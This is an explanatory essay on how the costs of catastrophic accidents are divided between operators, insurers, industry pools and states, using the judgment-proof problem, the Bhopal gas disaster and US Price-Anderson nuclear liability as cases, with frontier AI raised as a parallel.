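# Dividing the Cost of Catastrophic Accidents Between Operators and States, from Nuclear Power to Frontier AI

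## Why a large accident leaves losses that its operator cannot pay

A single accident involving a chemical plant, nuclear reactor or oil tanker can do more damage than its operator can pay for. The same may become true of frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Governments have tried many ways of dividing the cost of such accidents, and these differ widely in who pays.

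The difficult part of the cost is the *residual harm*, which is what remains of a loss after the responsible firm and its insurers have paid what they can or must. Five parties can bear some of the cost. The operator, the firm that runs the hazardous activity, pays out of its own assets. Its insurers pay up to the limits of their policies. Other firms in the industry may have to contribute, and the state may pay out of taxes. The victims bear whatever is left, even if no law or contract assigns it to them.

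### The judgment-proof problem

Accident law makes those who cause harm pay for it, both to compensate the injured and to give everyone a reason to be careful. It has two main rules. Under *negligence*, an operator pays only if it took less care than it should have, so a careful operator owes nothing even if its plant explodes. Under *strict liability*, an operator pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was.

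The choice between negligence and strict liability affects whether an operator builds a plant, as well as the victims' chances in court. Under negligence, a careful operator does not have to pay for accidents that happen despite proper care, so it can ignore them when it decides whether to build. Strict liability makes it pay for those accidents too, which gives it a reason to stay out of a business whose expected damage exceeds its profit.

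Neither rule works as intended on a defendant who cannot pay. Steven Shavell gave the standard explanation in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). He called a party judgment-proof if it could not pay all the damages it owed, so the term can apply to large firms as well as penniless individuals. Someone with 30,000 dollars treats a liability of 100,000 dollars exactly like one of 30,000, because he loses everything he has in either case.

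Suppose a firm with assets y spends x on care, which leaves a chance p(x) of an accident that causes a loss L. Society does best when x + p(x)L is as small as possible. If the firm is strictly liable, has assets smaller than L, and cares only about expected cost, it minimises x + p(x)y instead. An extra dollar of care then reduces the firm's expected payment by less than it reduces the expected loss to society, so the firm spends too little on care.

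Suppose a firm has $10 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss. A precaution costing $200 million a year would halve that chance.

| Expected yearly loss (dollars) | Without the precaution | With it | Saving | Cost of the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To society as a whole | 1 billion | 500 million | 500 million | 200 million |
| To the firm | 100 million | 50 million | 50 million | 200 million |

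If the firm takes the precaution, society gains 300 million dollars a year on balance, but the firm loses 150 million, so it skips the precaution. Any firm with only 10 billion dollars to lose would lose money on the precaution, so skipping it doesn't require recklessness or stupidity. The firm would need more than 40 billion dollars in assets for the precaution to pay for itself.

The same gap distorts the firm's decision about whether to operate at all. Run safely, the activity costs society 700 million a year, which covers the precaution and the 500 million of expected loss that remains. It is therefore worth running only if it earns more than 700 million a year, but the firm will run it without the precaution if it earns more than 100 million.

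A negligence rule gives the firm a slightly stronger incentive to take the precaution. If courts treat the precaution as the care a proper operator takes, a firm that buys it escapes liability and saves the whole 100 million. That is still too little to persuade this firm, but the assets a firm needs before the precaution is worth buying fall from 40 billion to 20 billion. Shavell found more generally that a lack of assets reduces care less under negligence than under strict liability, because proper care removes liability under negligence but only makes it less likely under strict liability.

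*On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later paper, reverses this ranking when care costs money, as it usually does for firms. One reason money matters is that spending on safety reduces what victims could collect, so safety effectively costs a firm less when it is near bankruptcy. This saving is trivial in the example, where it lowers the 40 billion threshold to 39.8 billion, and Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, pointed out that it shrinks as accidents become rarer. For the rare disasters discussed here, the shortage of assets matters a good deal more than the choice of rule.

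The firm could insure, but it has little reason to. A fair premium for full cover would be 1 billion dollars a year, and nine-tenths of that would pay for damage the firm would not bear if it were uninsured. In Shavell's 1986 model, a firm that cares only about average outcomes and has assets worth less than the possible loss never buys cover, and a firm that dislikes risk buys it only if its assets are above a certain level.

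Some evidence supports this theory. Cristian Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, reviewed the research on insurance and safety in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025). Trout reports strong evidence of the effect in studies of environmental damage, and cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling firms as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes.

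### Why insurers refuse some risks

A law could order the firm to insure for the full 100 billion, but the firm would then have to find someone willing to sell the policy.

Insurers set prices largely from past losses, and a new technology has few. Rare accidents make this worse. Trout observes that the probability of a low-frequency risk from a novel technology is very uncertain for insurers and will stay so for some time. An insurer that cannot tell whether the yearly chance of an accident is 1% or 3% cannot tell whether the fair premium in the example is 1 billion dollars or 3 billion.

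Insurance also depends on claims arriving separately. David Moss of Harvard Business School recounts that most private insurers in the United States left flood damage out of their ordinary property policies because a flood hits every policyholder in a valley at once, and they feared that one bad season could bankrupt them. *Courting Disaster* (Moss, 1999) also describes private companies that tried and failed to insure American farmers against many kinds of crop damage early in the twentieth century. A design flaw shared by every machine of one type would similarly bunch claims together.

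A single loss can also be too large for an insurer to pay. Suppose an insurer covers a hundred unrelated firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of a 1 billion dollar loss. It pays 1 billion in an average year, and would face more than six losses in one year less than once in ten thousand years, so a few billion in reserve is plenty. A single firm with a 1% yearly chance of a 100 billion dollar loss also costs its insurer 1 billion in an average year, but when the accident comes, the insurer needs a century's worth of premiums immediately. An insurer without that much capital is judgment-proof too, and its policy covers only part of the loss. In *Risk, Responsibility, and the Role of Government*, Moss (2008) lists the risk of default among the standing weaknesses of private markets for risk, since any private firm, however big, can default.

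Potential victims could insure themselves, and Shavell thought well-informed ones would, but people often don't. Moss reports that only about 11% of the people hit by the 1993 Midwest flood had flood insurance, although the federal government had offered it since 1968 and subsidised it for older buildings.

### The tools that regimes combine

Governments have responded by combining a fairly small set of tools in different proportions. Each tool affects the operator's reason to take care, the money victims receive and the industry's ability to grow, and a tool that improves one of these often worsens another.

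*Channelling* directs all claims, or all payment, to one party, usually the operator, and frees its suppliers and others from liability. Victims know whom to sue and need not work out which contractor made the mistake. The industry also grows more easily, since a valve maker can supply a dangerous plant without risking bankruptcy over an accident there. The effect on safety is mixed. The operator has a strong reason to check its suppliers, but a careless supplier no longer has to fear victims' claims, and if the supplier is richer than the operator, victims lose access to the firm better able to pay them. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, favours channelling responsibility onto a few firms with the money and information to act on it, and channelling probably works best when the responsible firms have both.

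A *liability cap* is a legal maximum on what the liable party must pay for one accident. Young industries ask for caps because they give investors a known worst case. A cap weakens deterrence if it is lower than what the firm could pay, and victims lose the difference. In the example, a cap of 5 billion dollars would cut the value of the precaution to the firm from 50 million to 25 million. A cap of 20 billion would change nothing, because the firm has only 10 billion to lose.

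The argument that liability caps help industry grow is old. Limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose only what they invested, is a kind of cap, and some scholars whom Moss cites doubt that heavy industry could have grown as fast without it. Moss thinks the rule worked because it moved risk onto the company's creditors, who then monitored the company. That defence does not apply well to accidents. A bank can charge a reckless borrower more or refuse the loan, but people living beside a plant become its creditors only when an accident harms them, which is too late to set terms.

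*Compulsory insurance* makes the firm pay every year for losses beyond its own assets. With full cover, the firm's fair premium would be 1 billion dollars without the precaution and 500 million with it, so the firm would spend the 200 million that the precaution costs to save 500 million in premiums. Victims can collect up to the policy limit. The industry grows more slowly, which is intended to the extent that the premium reflects the real risk.

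How insurance affects a firm's care depends on whether the insurer can observe that care. Shavell's example in 1986 was an electric utility with a nuclear plant. An insurer can easily verify that safety equipment is there, but it may not know how well the utility trains its operators, and once the policy is in place the utility has less reason to train them. His 2005 article adds that paying the premium can also reduce care, because it leaves the insured with less to lose. For example, a person with 200,000 dollars might face a liability of 1 million and hold 500,000 of cover. An accident would ruin him with or without the policy, but if the premium was 30,000, he has only 170,000 left to lose and so takes less care. Shavell concludes that where insurers cannot observe care, it may be better to require a minimum level of assets, even though this shuts out some poorer operators whose activity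 is worth having.

An *industry pool* spreads the cost of one firm's accident across its competitors. The pool may be a *mutual*, an insurer owned by the firms it insures, or it may rely on *retrospective premiums*, which every member owes only after one of them has an accident, as American reactor owners do. If twenty firms each commit 2 billion dollars, victims can claim up to 40 billion, which no single member could supply. Firms in a pool have a reason to watch one another, and they understand the technology better than an outside insurer would. A pool can also pay for safety research that no member would fund alone. Trout cites as a precedent American car insurers, which jointly financed an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. But a careless firm's rivals pay most of its bill, so a careful newcomer takes on the risks of the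 most careless incumbent. The pool is also weakened if the accident turns customers and regulators against the whole industry, because every member then loses business just as its payment comes due.

An *indemnity* is a promise, here usually by a state, to pay damages for which someone else is liable. No other tool does more for growth, and victims are paid by someone who can raise the money through taxes. But an indemnity does little to deter carelessness unless the operator pays a fee that falls as the operator becomes safer, and such a fee is hard to set. The United States calculated nuclear operators' indemnity fees by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed number. Trout notes that this gave operators no reason to run a plant more carefully once they had chosen its size.

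A *backstop* is a public commitment to cover losses above what private parties and insurers pay, so the operator and its insurers still have their own money at stake. It also draws insurers into markets they would otherwise avoid, because their own losses are limited. It is hard to decide what the state should charge for this cover. Moss suggested letting insurers pass up to 80% of their disaster risk to a federal reinsurer (an insurer of insurers), provided that they pass on the same share of the premiums. The state would then collect a price set by private firms with some of their own money at risk.

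*Recourse* is the right of whoever has paid victims to recover the money from another responsible party. It allows victims to be paid before the dispute over who should bear the loss is settled. Recourse against a negligent supplier restores some of the deterrence that channelling took away, but it also makes suppliers worry about liability again. Recourse against a party with no assets is worth nothing, so the judgment-proof problem arises here too.

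### The state that promised nothing

A government might decline to use any of these tools and announce that accidents are a private matter. Few people would believe it. In *When All Else Fails* (2002), Moss treats the management of risk as one of the main functions of American government, and federal disaster relief shows how far expectations have moved. In the 1880s President Grover Cleveland vetoed 10,000 dollars' worth of seed for Texan farmers ruined by drought, on the ground that the government should not support the people. Moss calculated how much of the damage from later disasters Washington covered:

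| Disaster | Federal share of estimated damage |
|---|---|
| Mississippi flood, 1927 | 3.3% |
| Hurricane Diane, 1955 | 6.2% |
| Pacific Northwest floods, 1964 | 12.8% |
| Tropical Storm Agnes, 1972 | 48.3% |
| Midwest flood, 1993 | 52.5% |

The 1993 floods are an example of such spending. President Clinton first asked for 2.5 billion dollars in aid. Members of Congress worried about the deficit and about rewarding people who had not bought insurance, and fiscal conservatives stalled the bill for about a week. But almost nobody in Congress was willing to deny flood victims aid because they were uninsured. The House passed the bill by 400 votes to 27, and the final package came to 6.3 billion dollars.

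Moss's evidence concerns natural disasters, where there is no company to blame, and he concedes that no long-run opinion polls directly measure the change in expectations. A legislature might be more reluctant to spend public money after an industrial accident, at least while the firm can still pay. But once the firm is bankrupt, its victims are in much the same position as flood victims, and it is hard to imagine a legislature treating them very differently. Trout argues that governments cannot credibly commit to refusing relief after a major disaster, so they carry the risk whether or not they admit it. A state that does not acknowledge this role is therefore still the insurer of last resort, but it collects no premium and sets no conditions.

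The opposing worry is *moral hazard*, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the loss. If people expect to be rescued, they build on floodplains and go without insurance. A speaker in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *Panel Discussion* (2006) said that after the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005, construction boomed in the parts of Florida that the storms had just flattened. This suggests moral hazard, but people build on coasts for many reasons. Moss, who has himself argued that relief encourages such building, calls the evidence mixed at best. He cites Howard Kunreuther, a leading researcher on disaster risk, who found that residents of hazardous areas apparently do not expect federal help. If so, they are unlikely to be taking risks because they count on that help.

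Moss's broader reply is that critics have raised moral hazard as an objection to every major American policy of this kind, including limited liability and deposit insurance, and that it proved manageable where somebody was responsible for monitoring the risks people took, as federal bank supervisors were under deposit insurance. The critics turned out to be right in the 1980s, when the federal government raised the insured amounts while deregulating savings and loan associations, and the associations took wild risks.

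In the worked example, the firm's financial incentive to take the precaution depends partly on whom the state would rescue. The firm stands to lose 10 billion dollars whether taxpayers or victims absorb the other 90 billion, so public relief for the victims does not reduce that incentive. It may reduce the victims' own incentive, since a town that expects compensation has less reason to fight the plant. Rescuing the firm is far more dangerous. If the state thinks the firm too important to lose and would cover its 10 billion as well, the precaution saves the firm nothing.

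## Bhopal: a chemical disaster with no compensation regime

On the night of 2 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas, escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. No law had settled in advance who would pay for a chemical disaster in the country. The wind blew the gas into the huts beside the plant and on into the most crowded parts of the city. The plant belonged to Union Carbide India Limited, and an American chemical company, Union Carbide Corporation, owned 50.9% of that firm. *In Re Union Carbide Corp. Gas Plant Disaster* (Keenan, 1986), a US ruling in the victims' lawsuits, cited estimates of up to 2,100 deaths and more than 200,000 injuries. By 2022 the official death count had reached 5,479.

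### From New York to a settlement

American lawyers filed the first suit within a week, and about 200,000 people eventually sued in 145 actions in American federal courts. In March 1985 India's parliament passed a law that gave the central government the exclusive right to represent all claimants and settle their claims. The government then sued in New York. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *India brings its Bhopal claim against Union Carbide to US*, the government argued that multinationals must answer for their operations worldwide and asked for punitive damages large enough to deter them.

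Union Carbide asked the court to dismiss the case under *forum non conveniens*, which lets a court decline a case that a court elsewhere is better placed to hear. The Indian government argued that its own courts were too slow and poorly equipped, while the American company praised them. Keenan sided with the company in 1986 because nearly all the witnesses and records were in India and Indian agencies had regulated the plant. But he required Union Carbide to accept the jurisdiction of the Indian courts, pay whatever they finally awarded, and open its files as widely as American procedure requires.

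An appeals court upheld the dismissal in January 1987 but removed the last two conditions. The judges thought New York law would generally make an Indian judgment enforceable anyway, and that both sides should have equal access to evidence, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Union Carbide Corp. Gas Plant Disaster at Bhopal, India* (1987). The victims could still sue in India, but Union Carbide no longer had to agree beforehand to pay if it lost.

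By then India had sued Union Carbide in Bhopal for about 3.3 billion dollars. It also asked for an interim payment, because the victims needed money long before a trial could end. A district judge ordered the company to pay 3.5 billion rupees, a higher court cut this to 2.5 billion, and both sides appealed to the Supreme Court of India, which encouraged them to settle. In February 1989 Union Carbide agreed to pay 470 million dollars, about 14% of India's claim, to end all civil and criminal cases over the leak. The victims' American lawyers had earlier negotiated a tentative deal for 350 million dollars, which India had opposed. In 1991 the Supreme Court upheld the 1989 payment but ruled that it did not end criminal liability.

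### What the victims received

The Supreme Court approved the sum in 1989 without assessing individual injuries. It worked from rough numbers of victims and average awards. The Supreme Court of India's *Union of India and Others v. Union Carbide Corporation and Others* (2023), an order on a later attempt to enlarge the settlement, sets those assumptions beside the actual number of cases:

| Type of loss | Average award assumed (rupees) | Cases assumed in 1989 | Cases by October 2022 |
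|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 233,000 | 3,000 | 5,479 |
| Injury of utmost severity | 400,000 | 2,000 | 23 |
| Permanent disability | 83,000 | 30,000 | 5,125 |
| Temporary disability | 50,000 | 20,000 | 34,343 |
| Minor injury | 20,000 | 50,000 | 527,727 |
| Loss of property | 15,000 | 50,000 | 555 |
| Loss of livestock | 10,000 | 50,000 | 233 |

At the settlement's exchange rate of about 16 rupees to the dollar, the average award for a death was worth roughly $14,600. There were 573,485 cases in total, nearly three times what the Court had assumed, and 92% were for minor injuries. Split equally, the $470 million would have come to about $820 per case.

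The victims did better than that in rupees, mostly by luck, because the dollar rose against the rupee while claims were pending. The fund also earned interest. In 2004 about 15 billion rupees remained after the first round of payments, and the Supreme Court ordered officials to distribute it in proportion to the awards already made, which roughly doubled what each person received. The fund has paid out over 30 billion rupees, or about 53,000 per case. Awards for injury ranged from 50,000 to 400,000 rupees, and a typical victim probably received an amount near the bottom of that range because the great majority of injuries were classed as minor.

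The Supreme Court of India thought this adequate. It cited an official finding that Bhopal's victims had received nearly six times what Indian road accident victims get. That is a fair reply to the charge that India treated them worse than other accident victims, but road accident awards are a low standard for a disaster that left people ill for decades. The numbers also depend heavily on how officials classified injuries. Officials put only 23 people in the most severe category, while the 1989 estimate had allowed for 2,000. The Court suggested that changes in classification might explain such gaps.

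### The parent company's separate legal personality

Union Carbide could afford the settlement and paid it on time, but the victims' clearest claim was against its Indian subsidiary. A subsidiary is legally separate from its parent, and limited liability protects the parent like any other shareholder, even if it owns most of the shares. The subsidiary's assets came to about 1 billion rupees, or 63 million dollars at the settlement's exchange rate, which would have covered 2% of India's claim.

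To collect more, the victims had to persuade a court to disregard the separation between the two companies, or show that the parent had itself done something wrong. They had evidence to support the second argument. Union Carbide had supplied the basic process design, and its employees audited the plant's safety in 1979, 1980 and 1982. Its managers in the United States also received reports of a 1981 gas leak that killed a worker at the plant.

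The company replied that it had provided only outline designs. The Indian firm had done the detailed design, which takes about 80% of the hours in such a project, and Indian staff ran the plant. The last American employee had left in 1982. Keenan found much of this persuasive on where a trial should take place, but he expressly declined to decide who was liable. The case then settled before a trial in India could decide liability. Bhopal therefore leaves it unclear how much a parent company can design and inspect before it becomes responsible for an accident.

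Even if the victims had won in India, they might not have been able to collect the full judgment. One of the judges who upheld the settlement in 1991 pointed out that they would have to go to the United States to enforce any amount above the subsidiary's assets. India's courts had by then adopted a stricter liability rule than American courts used. This could have made a judgment harder to collect, because Union Carbide could have argued that a judgment based on that rule violated due process.

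Residents who later sued in New York over polluted soil and water did no better. One action failed because the plaintiffs had sued too late, according to a judgment in a follow-up case, published by the environmental law research centre IELRC. An American appeals court also refused to order a clean-up because it would be difficult to carry out in a foreign country, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US Court Turns Down Bhopal Clean-Up Plea*. Ownership has since become more complicated, as the Indian firm ceased to be a Union Carbide subsidiary in 1994 and Dow Chemical bought Union Carbide in 2001.

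### A government on several sides of the case

India's government had been closely involved with the plant from the start. *Bhopal Plant Disaster*, a summary of the episode, describes an industrial policy that required foreign companies' subsidiaries to have Indian part-owners and any business using foreign technology to have a state licence. According to the evidence before Keenan, a ministry had asked during construction for information about the toxicity of the plant's chemicals, state officials inspected the finished plant, and the list of its licences filled five pages. The authorities had also investigated two earlier accidents there.

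The government also held shares in the Indian firm, and some people alleged that it was jointly to blame for the leak. Victims therefore challenged the government's right to represent them. The Supreme Court upheld the 1985 law because most of the victims were poor and illiterate, according to a summary by InforMEA, an environmental law portal. Hundreds of thousands of poor people could hardly have fought Union Carbide one by one.

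But the arrangement left the victims without a lawyer who worked only for them. A full trial would have examined the government's licensing and inspections as well as the company's design, and a settlement spared both parties that scrutiny. The government could even have a claim of its own, because the *Bhopal Gas Leak Disaster (Processing of Claims) Act, 1985* (Casemine's copy, 1985) includes the government in its definition of a "person". These facts do not prove that officials settled cheaply to protect themselves, since the victims needed money quickly and a trial followed by appeals could have lasted many years.

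The settlement also moved future risk onto the state. Union Carbide's counsel later described the 1989 order as requiring the government, which had sued the company, to defend it against any new civil claim. In 1991 the Supreme Court added that if the settlement fund ran short, India, as a welfare state, should make up the difference. The Court created this backstop seven years after the accident, and nobody had paid a premium for it. The Court also told the government to buy medical insurance for at least 100,000 people who might fall ill later, including children not yet born.

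The government never bought the insurance. It opposed the victims' attempts to reopen the settlement and told the Supreme Court that the victims had received more than the law would reasonably have awarded them. In 2010 it changed its position and asked the Court to make Union Carbide pay more. By 2022 it was seeking 49.5 billion rupees for its spending on relief and rehabilitation and 4.9 billion for environmental damage, on top of extra compensation for victims. The relief spending alone was larger than everything the fund had paid out, although much of it came later, when inflation had reduced the rupee's value.

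In March 2023 the Supreme Court of India refused to reopen the settlement. It reasoned that a settlement could be set aside only for fraud, which the government had not alleged. The judges called the government's failure to buy the insurance "gross negligence" and said it could not ask Union Carbide to pay for it. They also used the government's earlier statements about generous compensation as evidence that the fund had been sufficient. The state remained responsible for any shortfall, and people whose losses it did not recognise had to bear them.

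### Absolute liability and compulsory insurance

India's Supreme Court had meanwhile changed the law. In December 1985, a year after Bhopal, oleum, a fuming form of sulphuric acid, leaked from a factory in Delhi. In *M.C. Mehta v. Union of India*, the Oleum Gas Leak case of 1986–87, the Court adopted a rule of *absolute liability*. An enterprise that runs a hazardous activity must compensate everyone its accidents harm, and it cannot rely on the traditional exceptions to strict liability, such as an act of God or interference by a stranger. The Court added that compensation should rise with the size and wealth of the enterprise.

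This removes most of an operator's legal defences, but it does not solve the judgment-proof problem. The judgment also left people harmed by the oleum leak to bring separate claims for compensation. In the Bhopal case, the higher court that set the interim payment in 1988 relied on the rule, but the case settled before a trial could decide whether Union Carbide was liable under it.

The Public Liability Insurance Act of 1991 dealt with payment more directly by requiring owners who handle hazardous substances to carry insurance that pays accident victims fixed amounts of relief without proof of fault. Owners must also contribute to a relief fund when they pay their premiums, and victims can still sue for more. The original schedule gave only 25,000 rupees for a death, about a tenth of the average that the Supreme Court had assumed for Bhopal. At that rate, relief for all 5,479 Bhopal deaths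 would have cost 137 million rupees, less than 2% of the settlement. The Act is therefore better suited to providing emergency money than to compensating victims of a catastrophe.

Neither measure paid anything to the victims of the Bhopal leak. India has not had another chemical accident of that size, so neither has had to pay for one. Nuclear plants came under separate liability laws, passed in 2010 and 2025.

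### Who is paying for the site

The factory closed after the leak, but its waste stayed on the site, which the state of Madhya Pradesh owns. *MP to dispose of hazardous waste for memorial to Bhopal gas tragedy* (Hindustan Times, 2021) quotes officials who blamed the delay in removing the waste on uncertainty over whether the state or the central government should do it. The central government eventually supplied 1.26 billion rupees to dispose of roughly 340 tonnes of stored waste, according to *Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (Free Press Journal, 2024). In January 2025, trucks took the waste to an incinerator at Pithampur, in another district, and the burning finished that June.

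Burning the waste left about 900 tonnes of ash, and its disposal is also in dispute. Business Standard's *SC asks Bhopal gas victims' group to approach MP HC* reports that the Madhya Pradesh High Court rejected a plan in October 2025 to store the ash about 500 metres from people's homes, but allowed disposal there in December. Survivors fear that the ash contains mercury. In September 2026 the High Court refused to rely on a spoken assurance that the ash was within legal limits and demanded a written report. The Free Press Journal's *Bhopal Gas Tragedy* coverage of December 2026 says that the court has received a report on mercury and that the survivors' petition is still pending.

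The stored waste was probably the easier part to deal with. Campaigners say that thousands of tonnes remain buried in and around the factory, and survivors' groups cite official studies that found contamination across at least 40 square kilometres. The state government wants to build a memorial on the site. In ETV Bharat's *Bhopal Gas* (2026), four survivors' groups call that plan a cover-up and demand that the state sue Dow instead. The groups say the state government has never asked Dow or Union Carbide to pay for the environmental damage. The central government did ask Union Carbide to pay, but the Supreme Court dismissed that claim, among others, in 2023.

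## United States nuclear power: insurance, an industry pool and Congress

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which set out who would pay for a nuclear disaster, in September 1957, before the United States had a full-scale nuclear power station. It has amended the Act several times since. Today, the damaged plant's insurance would pay victims of a reactor accident first, followed by the owners of all the country's large reactors. Congress has promised to consider what else to do if that money runs out.

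### Sixty million dollars of insurance

A 1954 law had opened nuclear power to private companies, but they could not buy enough insurance. American insurers were willing to commit $60 million in total. In March 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated the industry, published a study called WASH-740. WASH-740 estimated that the worst accident it considered could cause up to $7 billion in property damage. The study treated such an accident as extremely unlikely, but that much damage would have been more than a hundred times the available cover.

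Power companies and their suppliers told Congress that they would probably stay out of the nuclear industry unless lawmakers limited their liability, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now licenses reactors. The companies had an obvious motive to say this, but their worry was reasonable, because a manufacturer like General Electric, which testified in 1957, could have put its whole business at risk by selling one faulty reactor.

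The Act gave the industry an indemnity and a liability cap. The operator of a large reactor had to buy the $60 million of insurance, and the federal government promised to pay up to $500 million more. Nobody owed victims more than the combined $560 million, which was 8% of the worst case in WASH-740.

### How competitors replaced the taxpayer

In 1965 Congress decided that whenever insurers offered more cover, the federal indemnity would shrink by the same amount. In 1975 it created an industry pool. If an accident anywhere in the country used up the damaged plant's insurance, every owner of a large reactor would owe a retrospective premium of up to $5 million per reactor.

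The pool grew with each new reactor, and the government's share fell. In November 1982 the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor, which brought the pool to $400 million. By then insurers were offering $160 million in coverage, so the pool and insurance together reached the $560 million cap, and the federal indemnity for large reactors ended.

Victims gained nothing from this. Other power companies would now pay what taxpayers would have paid before, but the total was still the $560 million that Congress had chosen in 1957, and inflation had removed most of its value. In 1988 Congress raised the contribution to $63 million per reactor and linked it to inflation. Figures from Arceneaux and colleagues show the effect:

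| Year | Most that victims could claim | In 2019 dollars | Who paid above the insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $560 million | $5 billion | Federal government |
| 1982 | $560 million | $1.48 billion | Reactor owners |
| 1988 | $7.34 billion | $15.86 billion | Reactor owners |
| 2020 | $13.4 billion | About $13 billion | Reactor owners |

The real value fell again after 1988 because reactors closed. The country had 110 reactors in 1996 and 94 in 2020, and each closure removes a contributor from the pool. As the industry shrinks, less money is therefore available to compensate people near the remaining plants, even if those plants are as dangerous as before.

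### A $50 billion accident

Suppose one reactor releases enough radiation to cause $50 billion of damage to the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, updated in July 2025, gives the current size of each layer of coverage. The plant must carry $500 million of private insurance per site, regardless of how many reactors the site has. The industry pool has 95 members: the 94 operating reactors and one retired unit whose owner still takes part. For each member, the owner owes up to about $158 million, plus a 5% surcharge if claims exceed the money available.

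| Source of money | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | Private insurers | $0.5 billion |
| Retrospective premiums | Reactor owners, $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | Reactor owners, $7.9 million per reactor | $0.8 billion |
| Remainder | Congress, or else the victims | $33.7 billion |

Two-thirds of the loss is left for Congress or the victims. The industry would also pay its share slowly. An owner has to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), so the pool would raise about $2.3 billion a year and take more than six years to pay its $15 billion. This limit protects power companies from going bankrupt over another company's accident, but it makes victims wait. Once payments pass 15% of the funds, a federal court must approve a plan for which claims to pay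 first.

If the company that caused the accident owned one reactor, it would owe the pool $166 million, a third of 1% of the damage. Every competitor would owe the same amount for each of its reactors. Under ordinary liability law, victims could have pursued everything the company owned. The pool therefore increases what victims can collect but reduces what the careless company pays them. The company would still lose a valuable reactor, which gives it a strong reason to avoid accidents, but the strength of that reason depends on the plant's value and not on how many people live nearby.

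More of the damage would be covered if several reactors failed together. The Congressional Research Service calculates that releases from three reactors at one site would raise the limit to $47.8 billion, because owners would pay into the pool once for each damaged reactor. On that reading, the same $50 billion of damage would be almost fully covered, and every owner in the country would owe about $500 million for each reactor it owned.

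Congress has only promised to act if damage exceeds these limits. In 1975 it committed itself to take "whatever action is deemed necessary and appropriate", and in 1988 it added the goal of full and prompt compensation and a procedure for preparing a plan. The Act does not specify where the money would come from. A future Congress could tax the nuclear industry, borrow, or decide that partial compensation was enough. Operators pay no fee for this backstop. People near a plant cannot easily insure themselves against the remaining losses, because all American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

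### Whom victims can sue and what they must prove

Dozens of companies may design, supply and maintain a reactor, and American law lets victims sue any of them. But the plant's insurance and the industry pool pay on behalf of whoever is liable. Lawyers call this *economic channelling* because it moves the cost to the operator's cover without changing who is legally responsible. After Three Mile Island, for example, the cover protected the plant's owners and every company that had supplied its design, equipment or maintenance. The international nuclear treaties mostly go further and make the operator the only party that victims can sue.

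Channelling does not help victims who cannot prove that anyone was at fault, and in the 1960s many states still required that proof after a nuclear accident. Under a change Congress made in 1966, the companies involved must give up most of their legal defences if the NRC declares an accident an *extraordinary nuclear occurrence*. Victims then need to prove only that radioactive material from the accident caused their injury or damage, and how much they lost. This amounts to strict liability, but only for accidents that the NRC puts in this category.

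Congress also relaxed the time limits for claims from such accidents, since cancers can take decades to appear. The 1966 law let companies reject claims made more than ten years after the accident. Congress extended this limit to 20 years in 1975 and abolished it in 1988, so victims now have three years to claim from when they learn, or should have learned, of their injury and its cause. They still have to prove the cause, which may be the hardest part of a cancer case because a tumour caused by radiation usually looks like any other.

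The NRC has never applied the waiver to a large accident. It decided that Three Mile Island, which produced the most claims under the Act, did not qualify, so the companies kept their ordinary defences.

### The cap in the Supreme Court

In 1973 an environmental group, a labour organisation and 40 people living near two planned nuclear plants in the Carolinas challenged the $560 million cap. A federal trial judge ruled it unconstitutional. He found that the cap bore no rational relation to the possible damage and encouraged carelessness, and that victims gave up their right to full damages without getting anything adequate in return.

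The Supreme Court reversed his decision in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). It held that Congress could reasonably limit liability to attract private companies into the industry. The justices considered damages above the limit very unlikely, and they relied on Congress's 1975 promise to act if they occurred. They also doubted that a cap would make operators careless, because the NRC had to license every plant and a utility would itself suffer enormous losses in an accident.

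On the last point, the Court compared the Act with what victims could realistically expect without it. Under ordinary law they could claim unlimited damages, but from a company that might be bankrupt. The Act gave them an assured fund and, after the worst accidents, a much easier case to prove. This argument uses the judgment-proof problem to defend a cap, and it is a good one if the fund is larger than what the operator could have paid. It is weaker for a cap of $560 million than for today's cap of $16.3 billion.

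To show that the Act harmed them, the plaintiffs had to establish that the plants would probably not exist without it. The trial judge found that they had done so, based partly on the industry's own testimony, and the Supreme Court accepted his finding.

### Three Mile Island

Nine months after the ruling, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers had $140 million of cover available. By the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area, insurance adjusters were ready to advance money for their living expenses. The adjusters asked families to return any unspent money and got back several thousand dollars. Insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

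Disputed claims took far longer. Insurers settled a class action over residents' economic losses, but the last of the litigation ended only in 2003, 24 years after the accident. Insurers paid $71 million in all. Arceneaux and colleagues attribute $42 million of that to claims and $29 million, about 40%, to the expenses of handling and fighting them.

Cleaning up the reactor cost about $973 million, nearly fourteen times as much, and took 12 years. Price-Anderson covers harm to the public but not the operator's own property. The NRC worried that the next operator might not be able to afford such a clean-up, so it began to require separate insurance. The minimum is now $1.06 billion per site.

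American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of insurance companies that provides the liability cover, received claims for 243 alleged incidents between 1957 and 2018, which together cost about $522 million, including Three Mile Island. No accident has used up the first layer of insurance. The record is therefore good evidence that insurers can pay quickly after a frightening accident that does little damage outside the plant, but almost no evidence of whether dozens of power companies would keep paying retrospective premiums for years, perhaps while their own reactors were shut on regulators' orders.

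### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of its worst accidents. Defenders reply that the system has cost taxpayers very little. Both can be right, because a government that takes on a risk for free is giving the industry something valuable even in years without an accident.

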